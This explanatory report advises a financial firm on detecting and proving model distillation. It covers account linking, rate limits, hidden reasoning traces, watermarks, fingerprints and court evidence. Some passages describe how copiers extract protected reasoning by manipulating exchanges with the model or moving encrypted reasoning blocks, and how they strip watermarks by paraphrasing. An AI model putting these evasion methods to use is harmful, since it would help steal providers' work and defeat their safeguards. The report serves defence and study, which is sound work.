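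As a partial solution, OpenAI and Anthropic let a business customer attach a code to each request that stands for one end user without revealing the user's name. The base developer can then see, for example, that a single user sent 4,000 questions last week, and alert the customer. However, a competitor who opens fifty accounts gets a different code for each, so the codes depend on the customer's sign-up checks to catch duplicate accounts.

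If another company hosts the model, the base developer may not see customers' prompts. Microsoft does not share them with OpenAI. Under its 2025 documentation, Microsoft could store prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, although approved customers could opt out of the storage and human review. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, abuse detection on Bedrock was fully automated, and model providers such as Anthropic had no access to customers' prompts or to the accounts where Amazon ran the providers' models. The firm should check the current terms for its model.

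These rules protect the banks' confidential questions, but they also make copying harder to detect. A host that deletes prompts after 30 days can't review all of a year-long copying campaign. Hosts also look mainly for harmful content, which questions about a company's net debt don't contain.

The downstream developer knows the most about its users, because it has their names, payment details and contracts. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, predicts that extraction will spread beyond the frontier labs as other companies open their models to customers.

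Providers' usage reports can help the firm watch for extraction if it gives each bank its own API key. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a tool, launched in October 2026, that breaks down usage by API key, workspace and the user or service account behind each request. The firm would learn little from this if it sent all its traffic through one key, but with separate keys it could see a sudden rise in usage at a particular bank. It would still need its own logs to find the person responsible.

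A reseller stands between the firm and the final user. It knows who is paying and can cut that customer off, but it earns money from the customer's traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI say some third-party aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service, automatically obscure information about their users. A reseller can also save the conversations it carries and sell them to labs, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

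| Party | What it can block | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer that runs the model | The firm's account, or one user if the firm sends user codes | Who the users are |
| Separate host | The firm's account or its deployment of the model | Who the users are, and whether the firm's terms allow what they are doing |
| Downstream developer | A user, a bank or a reseller | Who is behind a reseller, and where the answers go after a customer saves them |
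| Reseller | Its own customer | Whether that customer is passing access to someone else |

### When the firm runs the model itself

When a firm runs downloaded weights on its own machines, nobody else, including the base developer, can read the banks' questions or suspend the product because of one user's behaviour. The firm can also choose to hide the model's reasoning and token probabilities.

A firm that runs the model on its own machines has to build everything a provider would otherwise supply, including logs, limits and any software to detect extraction. It also has to guard the weights. The more serious disadvantage may be that it sees only its own traffic. A provider that has caught a proxy service attacking one customer can block that service before it reaches others, but a firm hosting its own model has no record of the service from earlier attacks elsewhere.

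Fine-tuning through a provider doesn't guarantee better protection, because the provider may not apply its newest defences to customers' tuned models. Before choosing this option, the firm should ask which defences would cover its tuned model, and whether the provider would report suspicious traffic to the firm or act on it without telling them.

A firm that runs the model on rented servers is in nearly the same position as one that uses its own machines, because the servers' owner normally has no reason to read the questions sent to the model. The important difference is whether someone else operates the model.

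### Why a limit on each account fails

The simplest defence is a rate limit, which caps how many questions an account can send in a given period. It works badly against someone who can open many accounts. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Dividing the exchanges of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in that order, by the number of accounts gives an average of

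$$\frac{150{,}000 + 3{,}400{,}000 + 13{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000} \approx 690$$

exchanges per account. Spread over a month, that would be 23 a day, which is ordinary use for a programmer. Anthropic didn't publish how long each account was active, so the real daily rate could have been much higher. A lifetime limit of 100 exchanges would have forced the labs to open about 165,000 accounts, but it would also have made Claude useless to most paying customers.

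The average differed greatly between the campaigns. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each sent at least 3,400 exchanges on average, while the other two labs' accounts averaged about 560. A per-account limit might have slowed Moonshot, but it would have done much less against the others.

The financial firm has an even harder problem because its competitor needs so few answers. With fifty accounts, the competitor could collect 5,000 answers in twenty working days by asking five questions a day from each, which is probably fewer than a bank's own analysts ask.

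Commercial proxy services resell access to frontier models through large networks of fraudulent accounts, some with the base developer and some with cloud platforms. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' extraction requests with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that looks at one of these accounts may see only a little extraction among a lot of normal use.

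### Linking the accounts

The defender therefore has to work out which accounts belong together and apply the limit to the whole group. Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. It thought DeepSeek was spreading the work across the accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

Any one of these signs can produce false links. The firm's 3,000 users form about 4.5 million pairs. If one innocent pair in a thousand matches by coincidence on a sign such as login hours, the firm gets 4,500 false links. If it requires a second, unrelated match that is equally rare, only four or five remain. But people at the same bank share an employer's card, an office network and working hours, so those matches are not independent. It makes more sense for the firm to treat each bank as one group and look for links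 between users who claim to work for different companies.

Repeated use of similar prompts is another sign. Anthropic published an example, similar to prompts it had seen, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". The request is unobjectionable on its own, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

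That example should worry the financial firm, because it could almost be the firm's own system prompt. The product puts the same instructions before every customer's question, so the provider receives tens of thousands of requests that repeat those instructions and concern one narrow subject. Most applications built on a model behave this way. Unlike a distiller's traffic, the firm's comes from one declared account, which is a good reason to tell the provider in advance what the product does.

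For its own monitoring, the firm should compare only what users wrote, leaving out the system prompt. Real customers tend to return to the companies they own or lend to, and ask follow-up questions when something looks odd. A copier is more likely to ask the same question about each company on a list, regardless of the answers. It can imitate a real customer, but then it has to use some of its questions on subjects it has already covered.

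### What each defence costs

An identity check makes each new account harder to open. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most often. Honest students and small companies now have to provide more proof of who they are. The financial firm can check identities more easily because it has only 200 corporate customers, and banks are used to proving who they are. It can call a bank's main switchboard to confirm that the person opening the account works there.

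Identity checks don't help when somebody steals a real customer's key. Anthropic's September threat report describes criminals who stole several companies' AI keys from their software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The firm could set an alarm for unusual spending and limit each bank's key to the bank's own network, although travelling employees would then need another way to log in.

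Providers can ban accounts quickly, but copiers can replace them. Just Security reports that new accounts took the place of those Anthropic had banned within hours. Anthropic has since closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Even two hours may be enough, because an account that sends a question every ten seconds gets 720 answers in that time.

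Bans and identity checks work better together because both raise the cost of each answer. If a fraudulent account costs $5 and yields 690 answers, the account adds less than a cent to the cost of each answer. If identity checks raise the account's price to $100 and faster bans cut its yield to 100 answers, it adds a dollar. That could make a campaign that needs millions of answers too expensive. It might not deter the financial firm's competitor, because paying an analyst to write each answer would cost about $33.

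Withholding token probabilities is less disruptive, but it mainly hinders specialised attacks on small classifiers and private training data, not ordinary copying. Customers lose out if they use the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. The firm could instead label each answer as high, medium or low confidence, which gives a copier far less numerical detail to work with.

Hiding reasoning traces is more controversial. McCanna (2026), in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the reasoning in his local session logs and found an encrypted signature but no readable text. He learned from the documentation that Anthropic holds the key and that customers normally see a summary. He warns developers to understand this before they promise an audit trail. A bank that asks the financial firm why its product rated a company as risky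 could therefore get an explanation written for customers, but no record of the reasoning behind the rating.

Full traces might not satisfy the bank either, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its answer. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, accepts this but still objects to hiding traces, because they are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong and because users have paid for those tokens. His objection is strongest for software that acts without waiting for approval, since somebody reading the trace might stop it before it does damage, and weaker for a financial product that only answers questions.

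### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they have achieved

Encryption doesn't fully protect hidden reasoning, because the model has to be able to read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, starting in July 2026, got the model to reproduce protected reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with it. They did this without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

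In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a cut of "around 90 to 99 percent" in the data distillers harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a more exact description of what was measured, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers".

So the figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers the distillers collected, and the financial firm's competitor wants those answers. It also comes from Anthropic's own estimates, which would fall if distillers switched to a method that Anthropic doesn't recognise, even if they copied just as much. The range is wide, since distillers get ten times as much at 90% as at 99%. Even 1% of a million traces would be ten times the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used to improve a Qwen model's mathematics.

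Anthropic trained a two-stage classifier to recognise requests meant to retrieve protected reasoning. At the same time, it tightened usage limits on accounts that repeatedly send such requests and restricted what customers can do with encrypted reasoning. The last change places the greatest burden on legitimate developers.

When Claude reasons before answering, the developer's software receives the reasoning in a block that it can't read and sends the block back with the next question, so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. A distiller could try moving the block into a different conversation and asking a model to write out what it contains. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a technical guide, describes two checks that make this harder:

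- The current model must be one that Anthropic allows to read the block. Older models can't read blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so a distiller can't take them to a model with weaker defences.
- On Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, everything before the block must be the same as when the model produced it. This includes the system prompt, the list of tools the model can use and all earlier messages. If anything has changed, the request fails or the model loses that reasoning.

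The second check can break legitimate software. Many applications put the current date in the system prompt, shorten old search results or replace the start of a long conversation with a summary. If the financial product used Fable 5.1 and updated a share price in its system prompt before each question, it could lose the model's earlier reasoning every time. To avoid this, the firm would have to keep the system prompt unchanged and add the new price in a later message.

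Anthropic applies the second check automatically to accounts created since 31 August 2026, but on older accounts it runs only when the developer's software requests it. A firm could therefore test its product on its own older account, find no problems, and then hear from customers with newer accounts that it doesn't work. The exemption also makes older accounts more attractive to distillers, although the first check still applies to those accounts.

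The classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to Radar Digital. If the financial firm's 3,000 users each ask ten questions a day, it could still block up to 30 questions daily. The number could be higher for a product that asks the model to show its working. Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, so the firm might pay for answers its customers never receive.

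Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last. This gap is important because the labs it accuses have the money and engineers to make such an attempt.

O'Shei reports that OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning from earlier prompts in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts succeeded at random at these rates, a distiller who wanted 1,000 traces would need fewer than 2,000 attempts against GPT-6 Astra and about 500,000 against GPT-6.2 Astra. But success is probably not random, because a distiller who finds a technique that works can reuse it, as Anthropic says one lab did. OpenAI's result therefore depends on how inventive its testers were. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*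 accordingly treats protecting individual requests as one layer and investigating coordinated campaigns as another.

Protecting the exact traces may also achieve less than these figures suggest. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, whereas a real copier would keep training the student model. When they added reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective failed. After this extra training, simple attacks using data easily available from current services improved a student's reasoning as much as stealing the full hidden traces did.

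In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security, however, students trained on exact traces outperformed students trained on high-level summaries, even after some light reinforcement learning. Both results could be right, since a copier may be able to reconstruct far more than a high-level summary contains, and may train for much longer than OpenAI did. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences could do better by considering a whole batch of data together instead of each response alone. That supports linking accounts, which doesn't depend on keeping the reasoning secret.

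### What the US agencies recommend

The NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations to American AI companies in September 2026. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs fit a lab that buys subscriptions in bulk and shares them among developers. A company relying on them would miss a competitor that asks the financial product five questions a day from each account.

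The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Unlike a ban, this doesn't alert the copier that it needs a new account. But the agencies say that Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A copier that compares answers from several accounts may well notice any alteration large enough to damage the student model.

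The financial firm should not alter its figures for suspicious users. If it changes a company's debt from €410 million to €430 million and the user turns out to be a bank's credit officer, the bank may make a bad loan and sue. Shorter explanations would be safer, because the customer would get less information without being misled. The firm should also ask its provider whether it alters answers, since the firm could otherwise unknowingly pass a wrong figure to a bank.

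The third recommendation is for model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share what they know so they can recognise a campaign spread over several services. The agencies say that copiers switch automatically to another route when a company blocks one. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes cooperation among the largest American developers.

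Sharing information about suspected distillers is the recommendation most likely to help against proxy networks, because no single company sees a whole network. A small downstream developer will probably benefit only indirectly, when its provider blocks a service that another company has reported. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one lab wrongly identifies a start-up as a distiller and the others rely on that judgement, the start-up could lose access to every leading model at once. Companies that share accusations therefore need to share corrections too, and give accused customers a way to appeal.

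### Innocent customers and competing suppliers

When copying is rare, even an accurate system can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. If the financial firm's monthly check wrongly flags 1% of its 3,000 users, it produces about 30 false alarms. If there is one copier and the check catches them, 30 of the 31 flagged users are innocent. The firm can reasonably investigate all 31 accounts, but it shouldn't ban them automatically.

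Some honest users behave much like copiers. A bank deciding whether to buy the product may send it 500 standard questions and save the answers to compare with a rival's. Academic researchers test models the same way. The Center for Data Innovation warns that badly drafted laws against distillation could criminalise normal academic benchmarking, and overly strict monitoring could also block it. The firm could offer registered test accounts with a higher limit and terms that forbid training, so evaluators have no reason to hide what they are doing.

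Monitoring also requires the firm to keep information that its customers would prefer it not to have. For example, a series of questions about one company's debts could reveal that a bank is preparing a takeover bid. If the firm deletes its logs after a week, it can't find a copier who works slowly, but several years of logs would be valuable to a thief. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after a short time, unless the account is under investigation, and to keep the account, time, number of questions and broad subject for longer.

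A base developer's monitoring raises a different concern, because OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the firm for financial customers. If one of them runs the firm's model, it can see how quickly the firm is growing, what the firm's customers ask and the system prompt's instructions for judging a company. Anthropic's investigation of MiniMax shows how much a provider can infer from traffic. There is no evidence that either company has used customers' traffic to design financial products.

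The firm can ask for a contract that limits the use of monitoring data to security and keeps it from the provider's product teams, but the firm would struggle to verify compliance. A separate host gives stronger protection if it withholds all traffic from the base developer, though the base developer then can't help find the copier. Self-hosting removes this conflict but leaves the firm to do all the monitoring.

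### Who should do what for the financial firm

The firm has to do most of the detection itself, because the other parties don't know its users or enforce its ban on training. It can assign the rest by contract.

| Party | Its main duties |
|---|---|
| Financial firm | Verify each corporate customer; give every user a separate login; set limits for groups of linked accounts as well as for individuals; investigate before banning |
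| Provider that runs the model | Block known proxy services; protect hidden reasoning and the tuned weights; disclose any altered answers; contact the firm before suspending it, except in an emergency |
| Bank | Keep its keys secure; close the logins of staff who leave; report use that it doesn't recognise |
| Reseller | Verify its own customers; send a separate code for each user; refuse further resale; neither sell transcripts nor keep them longer than it must |

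If the firm runs the model itself, it also takes on the provider's duties. It may then be better off refusing all resellers, since it would have no provider to warn it about a bad one.

When monitoring links fifty accounts, the firm should first save their logs and lower their shared limit. It can then call the companies where the users claim to work. A real customer, such as a bank, can explain a sudden burst of questions in a few minutes. If the company has never heard of the user, the firm should close the account and send written notice, which it will need if the copier comes back.

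## Proving that one model was trained on another's outputs

Suppose the competitor has launched its product, and its answers read much like the financial firm's. The firm first has to decide whether to prove that the competitor's model derives from the firm's weights or that the competitor trained it on the firm's answers.

A model can be trained on another model's outputs without using its weights, or the reverse. Cursor's Composer 2 started from Moonshot's weights, whereas a lab that trains its own model on Claude's answers has none of Claude's weights. A fingerprint, a distinctive behaviour or weight pattern that identifies a model, can help prove that someone stole the weights and still be missing from a model trained on the outputs, because that model can only learn a mark that forms a pattern in those outputs. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026),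 a study of models that control robots, hid a fingerprint in the random noise from which a model generates its actions. In models trained on those actions, a detector did no better than guessing, scoring 0.504 and 0.508 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cruder mark that made some actions repeat in a regular way scored between 0.74 and 0.87.

### How a watermark reaches a student

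An output watermark is a pattern of this kind. One widely studied scheme, known as KGW, works as follows:

1. The company running the model chooses a secret key.
2. Before the model writes each token, software combines the key with the few tokens just before it and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green" list.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often.
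4. Anyone who has the key can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, then T tokens of unmarked text should contain about γT green ones. The z-score measures how far the actual count, G, is above that:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens, even without the key. This inherited bias is usually small. If the student chooses green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%, 1,000 tokens will contain about ten extra green ones, giving a z-score of 0.7, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 tokens, the excess grows to about 1,000 and the z-score to 7.3, which is very unlikely to be chance. Testing a student therefore takes far more text than testing a single document for the watermark.

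Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) introduced this test for language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They trained a Llama 1 model on 100,000 questions and answers written by a Llama 2 model, varying how many were marked and what the tester could see. The table shows what share of marked training data was enough for detection, along with the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong from a model that never trained on marked text.

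| What the tester can see of the student | Tester kept the answers the copier collected | Tester kept no such record |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) |
| Only its text | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) | About 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

If the competitor mixes the firm's 5,000 answers with 95,000 from elsewhere, the marked share is 5%. Without logs or the competitor's weights, the firm would probably fail to detect the copying. With logs it has a reasonable chance, even if the competitor trained on little of the logged text. In a test with 5% marked data and access to the weights, the p-value was around 10⁻⁶ when the student had trained on 0.1% of the logged text, and below 10⁻³⁰ when it had trained on 10%. This is another reason to keep the full text from accounts under investigation.

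The test can give a false positive if it counts phrases that the student repeats from its prompt. The tester prompts the student with marked text, so these phrases may contain green tokens even if the student was never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues counted the repetitions, models that had never seen marked training data produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

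### What weakens the mark

The more preceding tokens the green list depends on, the harder the pattern is for a student model to learn. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested for inherited watermarks in a million tokens of a student's text. KGW was detectable when its lists depended on two preceding tokens, but not three. SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that uses the key to choose among likely words, was undetectable even with two.

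A copier can also weaken or remove the watermark by rewriting the answers before training. In the same study, an ordinary paraphrasing tool removed all sign of the two-token KGW mark. For the one-token mark, it raised the p-value from about 10⁻⁷⁸ to about 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence. Two attacks aimed specifically at the watermark left no convincing trace in any setting, and one did so without making the student model worse. Pan and colleagues also found that marks can collide when a student learns from several marked teachers.

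But a model can carry a watermark that isn't readable in its text. *TextSeal* (2026) used SynthID-Text with three preceding tokens and reliably detected the watermark in a student model. The testers had the student's weights and the exact reasoning traces it had trained on, which the financial firm would get only if the competitor or a court provided them.

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a better test for someone who can see only text. The teacher answers a set of questions under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. The tester then uses a small separate model to compute a gradient for each set of answers, which is the change to the small model's weights that would make those answers more likely. The tester does the same with the suspect's answers, subtracts what ordinary models have in common, and ranks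 the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. If the suspect was not trained on the teacher's outputs, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

Chang and colleagues tried this on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, using a mark that depended on the three preceding tokens. The real key ranked first for 45% of them, whereas the text-only test from 2024 detected 1.3% at the same false-alarm rate. In a separate check, the new test flagged none of 50 students trained entirely on unmarked answers.

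The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data was marked, and it caught more than 90% of student models only when about three quarters was marked. It also caught more students with larger LoRA adapters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 16% of students with rank-16 adapters and all of those with rank-512 adapters. A competitor that trains a small adapter on a mix of marked and unmarked data could easily escape detection.

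The next table shows how often the test detected student models after other changes, using a looser standard that would wrongly flag 5% of models not trained on the teacher's outputs.

| What the copier did | Students caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 100% |
| Lightly rewrote the answers before training | 90% |
| Moderately rewrote them | 5% |
| Heavily rewrote them | 0% |
| Trained the student further by reinforcement learning | 100% |
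| Trained it further on maths in eight languages | 21% |
| Trained it further on code and science reasoning | 6% |

Rewriting the answers did not harm the copier's model. Student models trained on rewritten answers scored above 77% on a school maths test, compared with 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. This contradicts *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which argues that any change strong enough to hide a mark also ruins the reasoning the copier wanted. The paper's mark is an association between ideas, placed in 10% of the reasoning traces, and paraphrasing made it easier to detect. Its argument may hold for marks in the meaning of a text, but it fails for marks in the choice of words.

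The test questions also have to match the subject the student model was trained on. Chang and colleagues identified 95% of one group of student models trained on maths when they used questions like those in the training data, but only 22% with simple school problems and 4% with general conversation, which is about what chance would give. A teacher model's owner seldom knows exactly what the student was trained on, so *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests its own mark with related questions instead of the training questions. The financial firm has an advantage here because a rival product would probably have been trained on questions about company accounts.

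Whether heavy earlier training protects a student from detection is less clear. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that the watermark's z-score fell from about 20 in the teacher's text to about 6 in the student's, still above their threshold of 4. They attribute the fall to what the student already knew. However, Chang and colleagues detected 92% of students built on the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B and only 24% of those built on its less trained base version.

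A competitor might avoid copying any text by using the firm's product only to grade its own model's answers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark hidden in the scores can still pass to a model trained on them and remains detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weaken it more than that training does.

### Secret prompts and natural resemblance

A model's owner can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a set reply to a secret prompt, such as a nonsense phrase. If a competitor's product gives the same reply, it probably contains the original model's weights. The fingerprint does little to detect training on the model's outputs, because a competitor that doesn't know the secret prompt is unlikely to send it and collect the reply.

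Suppose the firm has planted ten such prompts, and an unrelated model would match each reply with a probability of 1%. If the matches are independent, the probability of exactly five is

$$\binom{10}{5}(0.01)^5(0.99)^5 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

or about 2.4 in 100 million. Counting six or more matches as well barely changes the figure.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that unrelated models match 1% of the time and that matches are independent. If the rate is 10%, the probability of exactly five matches rises to about 1 in 670. If the prompts resemble one another, the matches are not independent, because a model that happens to match one is likely to match others. The prompts could also have leaked. A 1 in 1,000 chance that an employee posted the list online and the competitor innocently trained its model on it is about 40,000 times the probability of five independent coincidences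 at the 1% rate.

Someone who steals a model can try to remove its fingerprint by training the model to forget the fingerprint prompts or by altering its replies. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues) found that these attacks cut the success rate of earlier methods to 0%, while its own method stayed at 100% on 12 models. The method scrambles the prompts with a separate encoder that the thief never receives, and it accepts replies that are close enough to the expected one.

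Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens watermarks built into a model's weights. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) built such watermarks into two models so that they produced marked text. After 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary text, its detector still recognised 60% of one model's marked texts and 66% of the other's. Two older methods recognised between 17% and 39%. The detector wrongly flagged about 1% of texts from unmarked models given the same further training.

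To use a passive fingerprint, a tester compares how the models naturally behave or how their weights are arranged, without having planted anything beforehand. A firm that took no precautions can therefore still use one, but a dishonest claimant can too. Some methods search for a string of characters that makes a particular model answer "314" when asked for a random number. Xiong and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can find such prompts and falsely claim to own it. A claimant could also try thousands of prompts on two products and show the court only the ones that produced matching answers.

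### Two products on the same base

Passive comparison is especially unreliable for fine-tuned models. If the firm and its competitor both built on the same version of Llama, their products share most of their knowledge and many habits of phrasing. A fingerprint of Llama would appear in both, even if the competitor had never seen the firm's product. Sander and colleagues used different base models for their teacher and student because a shared one could have biased the results.

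The firm therefore needs to know how often its product agrees with products that were not trained on its outputs. Suppose the competitor's product agrees with the firm's on 82% of test questions. If the untouched base model agrees on 79%, and three unrelated financial products on the same base agree on between 77% and 83%, then the competitor's 82% is no evidence of copying.

Shared mistakes are more useful evidence of copying. If the firm's analysts consistently misclassify one kind of lease, and the competitor's product makes the same mistake while the base model and the unrelated products don't, copying becomes a much better explanation. In *Feist*, four fictitious listings that the telephone company had planted in its directory turned up in its rival's. The company proved the copying but lost because it had no copyright in the listings.

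A watermark from the base developer doesn't identify the firm either. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text that Anthropic is adding to Claude, and says that nobody can trace the mark to a particular person or organisation. If the firm built on Claude and found Claude's mark in the competitor's product, the mark might have come from the firm's answers, the competitor's own Claude account or Claude's text on the web. The finding would be more useful to Anthropic than to the firm. The mark is also sparse in factual text, because it works only where several words would do equally well, and only one figure can correctly follow "net debt rose by".

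A watermark that only the firm uses would avoid the problem of the shared base, because building on the same version of Llama would not make the competitor's model match the firm's secret key more closely than 999 decoy keys.

### Who can add the firm's own mark

A firm that runs downloaded weights controls how its model chooses each token, so it can add its own watermark. If a provider hosts the model, the provider controls this, and the firm would have to ask it for a private watermark key. The firm would also need the provider's help to run Chang and colleagues' test, which asked the teacher model 512 questions under each of 1,000 keys, for a total of 512,000 answers.

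Such help may be hard to get. Stellman (2026) says in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that labs tightly control their keys and detectors, and that most people can't test for Claude's mark. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service, but the service would detect Claude's mark, not one belonging to the firm.

Because the firm controls its training data, it could in principle watermark its analysts' answers before uploading them. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark by itself. However, learning a subtle watermark takes many examples, and 5,000 answers may be too few. The watermark also fades with later training on ordinary text. Someone else could also train a model to imitate the watermark and frame the firm or a rival.

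*Asking Back* (2026) puts its mark in how a model interacts with users, which may be more practical for a defender who can't control token probabilities. Gemma students reproduced the behaviour with 89% of the teacher's fidelity, OLMo students with 81% and Qwen students with 45%. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, the students kept from 21% to 112% of it, so the choice of student makes a large difference.

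The financial firm could use a mark that customers would hardly notice, such as the order in which the product lists four ratios. There are 24 possible orders, and the firm could use a secret key to choose one for each industry. An unrelated product that chose orders at random would have about a one in eight million chance of matching the firm's orders across five industries. Real products don't choose at random, so the firm should avoid the orders that analysts normally use and check which orders other products use. Nobody has tested this mark on student models, but it leaves every figure correct.

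The firm should check that its provider's terms allow such a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, as part of the company's commitments under the EU's code of practice. Software that rewrites much of each answer to add the firm's mark could erase Anthropic's.

### What a court would need

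An American judge decides whether a technical expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge can consider whether others can test the method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. A test with decoy keys has a clear false-alarm rate, unlike an expert's impression that two products sound alike.

Even so, a p-value of 1 in 1,000 doesn't mean that the competitor is 99.9% likely to have copied, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as they can in the firm's account checks. Suppose the firm tests 500 products at that threshold, only one product is a copy, and the test catches 45% of copies. On average, it will flag 0.45 copies and 0.5 products that aren't copies. A positive result is much stronger evidence if the firm tested only one product, which it already had good reason to suspect. The court therefore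 needs to know how many products, prompts and methods the firm tried.

A positive result also doesn't show how the competitor got the answers. A bank may have published them in its reports, or a data vendor may have sold them. To connect the training to a breach of contract, the firm needs logs showing which account collected the answers, when, and which terms the account's owner had accepted. The date matters because answers collected after the competitor finished training can't explain how its product behaves.

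The firm has an interest in the result, so a neutral expert should run the test. The expert should fix the method in advance and include, for comparison, products built on the same base model but not trained on the firm's outputs. Where possible, the expert should query the competitor's product through an ordinary account, because a competitor that recognises the test could change the product's replies. The competitor should have to preserve the version under test, in case it releases a new one during the lawsuit.

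The competitor has a right to challenge the evidence, but seeing the secret prompts would help it remove the fingerprint. Xiong and colleagues warn that revealing even one prompt and reply in a lawsuit could help a thief defeat the next one. They propose that a registration authority hold the prompts and a trusted judge run the test. The firm could avoid the need for a new authority by depositing a sealed, dated list of prompts with a notary before it launches the product, which would show that it didn't invent them after seeing the competitor's replies. The court could then let only outside lawyers and experts see the list, and the firm could save some of the prompts for another case.

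The competitor's weights and training data would be better evidence than its model's answers. When a copier had moderately rewritten the firm's answers before training on them, a test on the student model's weights caught 55% of students when run with the original answers and 100% when run with the rewritten ones, at a 5% false-alarm rate. But an expert who had the competitor's training set could search it for the firm's answers directly, so the statistical test may be most useful at the start of a lawsuit. xAI's case against OpenAI failed because its accusation wasn't plausible enough to proceed. A strong test result, together with logs, could persuade a judge to order the competitor to hand over its training data.
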